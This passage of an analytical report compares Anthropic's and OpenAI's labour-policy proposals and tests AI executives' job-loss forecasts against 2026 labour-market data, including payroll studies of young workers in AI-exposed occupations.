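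Anthropic is more precise about when to act but often just as vague about how much to spend. It defends this by citing uncertainty, and it is right that nobody should set the size of a basic income now for an economy that may never exist. But it recommends wage insurance at today's unemployment levels, so the same argument doesn't excuse leaving out a rate and a cap.

Retraining's record is too poor for either company to rely on it heavily. Anthropic says the evidence on traditional government programs is mixed and that job-recommendation systems have had modest effects. But it reports significant income gains for participants in short programs tied to employers in growing industries. Those programs succeed partly because they train people for jobs that exist. If AI spreads to the new occupation while people are still training for it, the programs may not work as well as they have in the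 past.

Anthropic makes that point itself and is funding new trials. Its framework centers on income support, so its plan doesn't depend on retraining every displaced worker. The trial results may still come too late, because following workers long enough to measure their earnings could take years. Anthropic therefore wants researchers to share results early.

Critics also see self-interest in OpenAI's proposals. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* called the paper marketing copy presented as policy. It singled out the section on helping workers start AI-powered businesses for giving no role to state or federal government. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported the harsher charge that OpenAI's ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

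The criticism that the paper is marketing is persuasive for the proposals that would sell more AI, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would suggest higher taxes on corporate income and AI returns. Though Gardels accepts that people should be suspicious of the company's motives, he thinks the paper deserves serious attention because elected politicians have offered nothing as comprehensive. The Searchlight Institute also warns about OpenAI's financial interest but finds "a solid foundation of redistributive ideas". That interest is a reason to check who would pay for the proposals, not a reason to reject good ones.

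The companies have committed to very little on sharing the gains. Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" and that AI companies with transformative returns have an obligation to share them. Neither statement specifies a tax, and Anthropic can wait to take a position until there is an actual bill. OpenAI also risks little by suggesting higher corporate taxes while Congress is unlikely to enact them. Angelo saw little appetite for AI regulation in the Republican-controlled Congress when the paper came out.

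Anthropic's $350 million pledge is more substantial, and outsiders will be able to see whether the grants and fellowships appear. But it is small compared with the programs it is meant to inform. If one million workers each received the $12,000 a year in the wage-insurance example, the payments would cost $12 billion a year, more than 34 times the pledge. Anthropic says voluntary action can't replace a government response, so its position on a tax to fund that response matters more than the size of its research fund.

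## Job forecasts compared with labour-market data

Anthropic's plans for responding to 10 percent unemployment and OpenAI's automatic safety nets matter most if AI eliminates jobs faster than people can find new ones. That hasn't happened yet. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. The best evidence of harm is that employers are hiring fewer workers in their early twenties into occupations that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

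### What the leaders forecast

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He gave no probability.

Amodei has shifted his emphasis several times since, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. By May he sounded more hopeful. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive.

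If AI makes workers faster, they will all keep their jobs only if demand for their work grows enough. If an accountant can prepare each tax return in a tenth of the time, a firm must sell ten times as many returns to keep all its accountants. Demand might grow that much for software, which people seem to want in almost unlimited amounts, but this is harder to imagine for tax returns.

In June Amodei was more pessimistic again and said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Anthropic wrote something similar in its economic framework that month, but said it could not predict how much displacement to expect.

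Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published a much less alarming assessment in July. He saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. He and Amodei could both be right, since Amodei's forecast extends almost three years beyond McCrory's, but unemployment would then have to rise to 10 percent quickly.

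According to Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Altman has said he expected AI to have displaced more people by now than it has. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense" and argued that AI increases the demand for labor. Fairlie and Wu's introduction quotes Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, who is "especially worried about young people" because he expects fewer entry-level openings. It quotes no forecast from Hassabis or from anyone now running Microsoft.

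### Measuring exposure to AI

Most studies of AI and jobs compare occupations by their "exposure". In *AI and Labor Market Trends*, Chandar (2026) explains exposure in terms of which tasks a job involves and how well AI can do them. Mathematicians, proofreaders and court reporters are among the most exposed, and home health aides are among the least.

The most widely used exposure scores come from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks in O*NET, the Labor Department's catalog of occupations. In the version economists usually use, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would require extra software built around the model. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, four of the first kind, four of the second and two of neither. Its score is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Researchers sort occupations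 into five groups, from least to most exposed.

A high score means AI could help with much of the work. It doesn't show that any employer uses AI, or that the help would replace a person. The ratings also come from a model several generations old.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) combined these scores with records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Their August 2026 version follows between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026.

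The study found no widespread job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If both sets of occupations had started with 1,000 young workers, the exposed set would now have 890 and the other 1,100. The exposed set would therefore be 210 workers, or 19 percent, smaller than if it had kept pace. The study's headline number is this 19 percent gap between the two sets, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap.

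The gap comes from reduced hiring, which layoff statistics would not show. Since 2022, young people in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, but employers have hired fewer young people into these occupations.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do and found that young workers' employment fell most where users tend to hand whole tasks to the model. A one-standard-deviation increase in such use was associated with about 10 percent lower employment growth for this age group. There was no such decline where people mostly work alongside the model.

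The shortfall was 15 percent in data up to July 2025, so it has widened by about four points in a year. More recent figures from the same project show a smaller gap for workers as a whole. Jobs in highly exposed occupations grew by 0.1 percent in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1 percent in the least exposed (Richardson, *Canaries Dashboard*).

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

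The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic had another reason to stop hiring. A hiring freeze mostly affects people who don't have a job yet, many of whom are young. If occupations exposed to AI had also grown unusually fast beforehand, higher rates and over-hiring could produce the same pattern in employment data as AI would.

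Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those 30 points to the end of that boom. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, and the decline continued long after interest rates had peaked.

The researchers also tested rival explanations. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changed the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to rates before 2020, mainly in industries that make goods. Leaving out technology firms also made little difference, which is fairly good evidence against the claim that the whole pattern results from those firms' earlier over-hiring.

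Differences in education cast more doubt on the AI explanation. When the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to about 9 points. In their other sample, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. Something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt graduates' prospects. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

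The payroll sample also covers only part of the economy. A large Census survey for 2022 to 2024 showed a gap of 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, while the payroll data showed 13. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but they diverge in education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its survey explain part of the difference.

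Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in the summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* reports that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes. AI has probably reduced hiring of young office workers since 2024, but 19 percent overstates its effect.

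### Studies that find no clear effect

Fairlie and Wu looked at graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, when a new class was searching for work and AI use at companies was at its highest yet. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Unemployment among these graduates did not jump compared with the previous four summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees.

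Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who want a job but aren't searching for one. Including them raised the graduate unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the rate still didn't increase significantly in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment rose more in occupations suited to remote work. Other economists have suggested that remote work itself makes companies less willing to train beginners.

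McCrory found no rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers in less exposed jobs.

These results conflict with the payroll study less than they appear to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't change even though software companies have one fewer young worker. McCrory himself noted that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had slowed. The household survey could also miss a modest effect because its sample is small once researchers divide it by age and occupation.

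Workers' own reports suggest that few have lost jobs to AI. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent reported a promotion related to it. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes the survey, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned.

If Dixon's 3 percent held for all of the roughly 160 million American workers, almost 5 million people would have lost jobs to AI in three and a half years. By contrast, the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted nearly 55,000 US layoffs in 2025 that companies attributed to AI, according to the Miami Herald. Neither number is reliable. Dixon's 3 percent is fewer than 40 people, some of whom may have guessed wrongly about why they lost their jobs. Companies, for their part, don't have to give the real reason for a layoff.

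Companies may also have reasons to blame AI for job cuts. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes suspicions of "AI washing", in which a company presents cuts as progress in AI to hide earlier over-hiring and impress investors. Meta laid off about 8,000 people in May 2026 and cited a pivot to AI. That could mean AI now does their work, or that Meta wanted to spend the money for their salaries on data centers. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting.

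Some evidence instead links AI use to job growth. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports a study by Ramp, which manages company expenses, and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. In the study, companies that used AI intensively grew their total and early-career staff by 10 to 12 percent compared with similar companies that adopted it more slowly. But growing companies buy more of everything, including AI, and a company that gains customers through AI may take them from a rival that then cuts staff. Two Harvard researchers replied that the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

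### What the companies' usage data measures

Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to the tasks in O*NET. It estimates how much Claude use relates to each occupation, and whether users delegate a task or work through it with Claude. The first release covered only Anthropic's consumer apps. Later releases also cover use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software.

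The index is useful because it measures what people do with AI instead of what a model might be able to do. McCrory used Anthropic's data to point out that there is no O*NET occupation in which Claude handles every task. But the index counts tasks, not employees, so like other usage data it can't show whether a firm has cut staff. A student who asks Claude to fix a program adds to the total for software development without working as a developer. Anthropic says that one company's data "cannot tell the whole story".

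OpenAI has studied how people use Codex, its coding agent. According to Windfall Trust, 98 percent of OpenAI's employees had used Codex in the previous month, compared with 17 percent of users at other organizations and 1 percent of individual users. The share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take a person an estimated eight hours rose from 2 to 26 percent in six months.

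This shows that people are handing AI much larger pieces of work. OpenAI thinks other companies will come to use AI as its own staff do, but its employees have unlimited use of the product and presumably like AI more than most people do. The study mainly measures output in tokens, which is a poor measure of finished work because an agent can use a huge number of tokens on a task and still fail.

Adoption surveys suggest that most companies are far behind OpenAI. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), about a quarter of US businesses use AI, rising to more than 60 percent in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. The 53 percent is higher than the Census figure partly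 because large companies employ many people but count as one business each, and because employees can use AI without their employer adopting it.

AI may have had little effect on jobs so far only because most workers rarely use it, in which case the effect could grow quickly. Or adoption may be low because employers have found AI less useful than its makers expected.

### Which forecasts can already be checked

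| Forecast | Deadline | Evidence by early December 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: unemployment could reach 10–20% | May 2030 | 4.0% in November | A rate that stays below 10% until then |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2030 | Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations down about 11% since late 2022 | Entry-level office employment well above half its 2025 level |
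| McCrory: AI will not noticeably raise unemployment | July 2027 | 4.0%, down from 4.2% in June | A clear rise, concentrated in exposed occupations |
| Altman: more displacement by now | Already passed | Less than he expected, by his own account | Already wrong |
| Huang: AI does not reduce jobs | None | Total employment in the payroll sample still growing to June | A lasting fall in total employment that other causes can't explain |

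Amodei's unemployment forecast is the easiest to check because it uses a published number and a date. The earliest date he gave has passed, but the forecast runs until 2030. For unemployment to reach 10 percent, roughly 10 million more people would have to be out of work and looking for a job.

His forecast about entry-level jobs is harder to judge because no agency counts "entry-level white-collar jobs". The payroll study is probably the closest substitute. If its 19 percent shortfall kept widening by four points a year, it would reach about 35 percent by mid-2030. That would be a serious problem for young people, but it is still less than half, and not all of the gap is due to AI. The gap could widen faster if AI spread faster.

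McCrory's forecast is the next to reach its deadline. It would be hard to disprove, because he could attribute any rise in unemployment to something other than AI. The fairest test would be the comparison he made himself, between unemployment in jobs more and less exposed to AI.

A low unemployment rate can also hide job losses. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell, because about 178,000 people left the labor force. Over the year, the labor force shrank by 1 million. If all of those people had looked for work and not found it, unemployment would be about 4.6 percent. That is an upper limit on what the rate might be hiding, because people also retire or leave for other reasons. AI may not explain any of it. CBS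 News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

The unemployment rate could greatly understate job losses in a real crisis. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes four scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the most severe, AI permanently displaces 6 percent of workers, but unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points because most of the displaced workers stop looking for jobs. Starting from today's 4 percent, unemployment would reach about 6 percent. Amodei's forecast would then be wrong even though millions of people had lost work to AI, and Anthropic's plans for 10 percent unemployment would not have started.

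Forecasters should therefore specify a level of employment as well as a level of unemployment. Amodei's January warning and Huang's denial include neither level and no date, so Amodei can always say that the job losses are still to come, and Huang can say the same of the new jobs.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

A company that says its product could replace half of all junior office staff is also telling employers how much they might save on salaries. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who could be interested in those savings. Windfall Trust cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from API calls, which are made mostly by businesses and developers that build Claude into their own software. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares, and investors will pay more for a company that might take over much of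 the world's office work than for one that sells a writing assistant.

Amodei's reply, quoted by Quartz, is that AI companies "have a duty to be honest about what's coming". The warnings also work against Anthropic's financial interests, because frightened voters are more likely to support taxes and restrictions that would reduce its profits. Brookings averaged several polls and found that about three-quarters of adults fear AI will cause job losses. Nearly 200 economists and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, share the companies' concern. They signed a letter coordinated by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that warned of AI's economic risks, including job displacement, and also described its opportunities.

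Huang's reassurance may also be marketing, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need and he benefits if the public is relaxed about how companies use them. So we can't tell from financial motives whether Amodei or Huang is right.

McCrory's essay is the best evidence that Anthropic is doing more than advertising. A company trying only to impress employers would be unlikely to publish its own economist's finding that AI has barely affected the labor market. Anthropic could go further by reporting how staffing changes at businesses after they adopt Claude, which its Economic Index doesn't measure.
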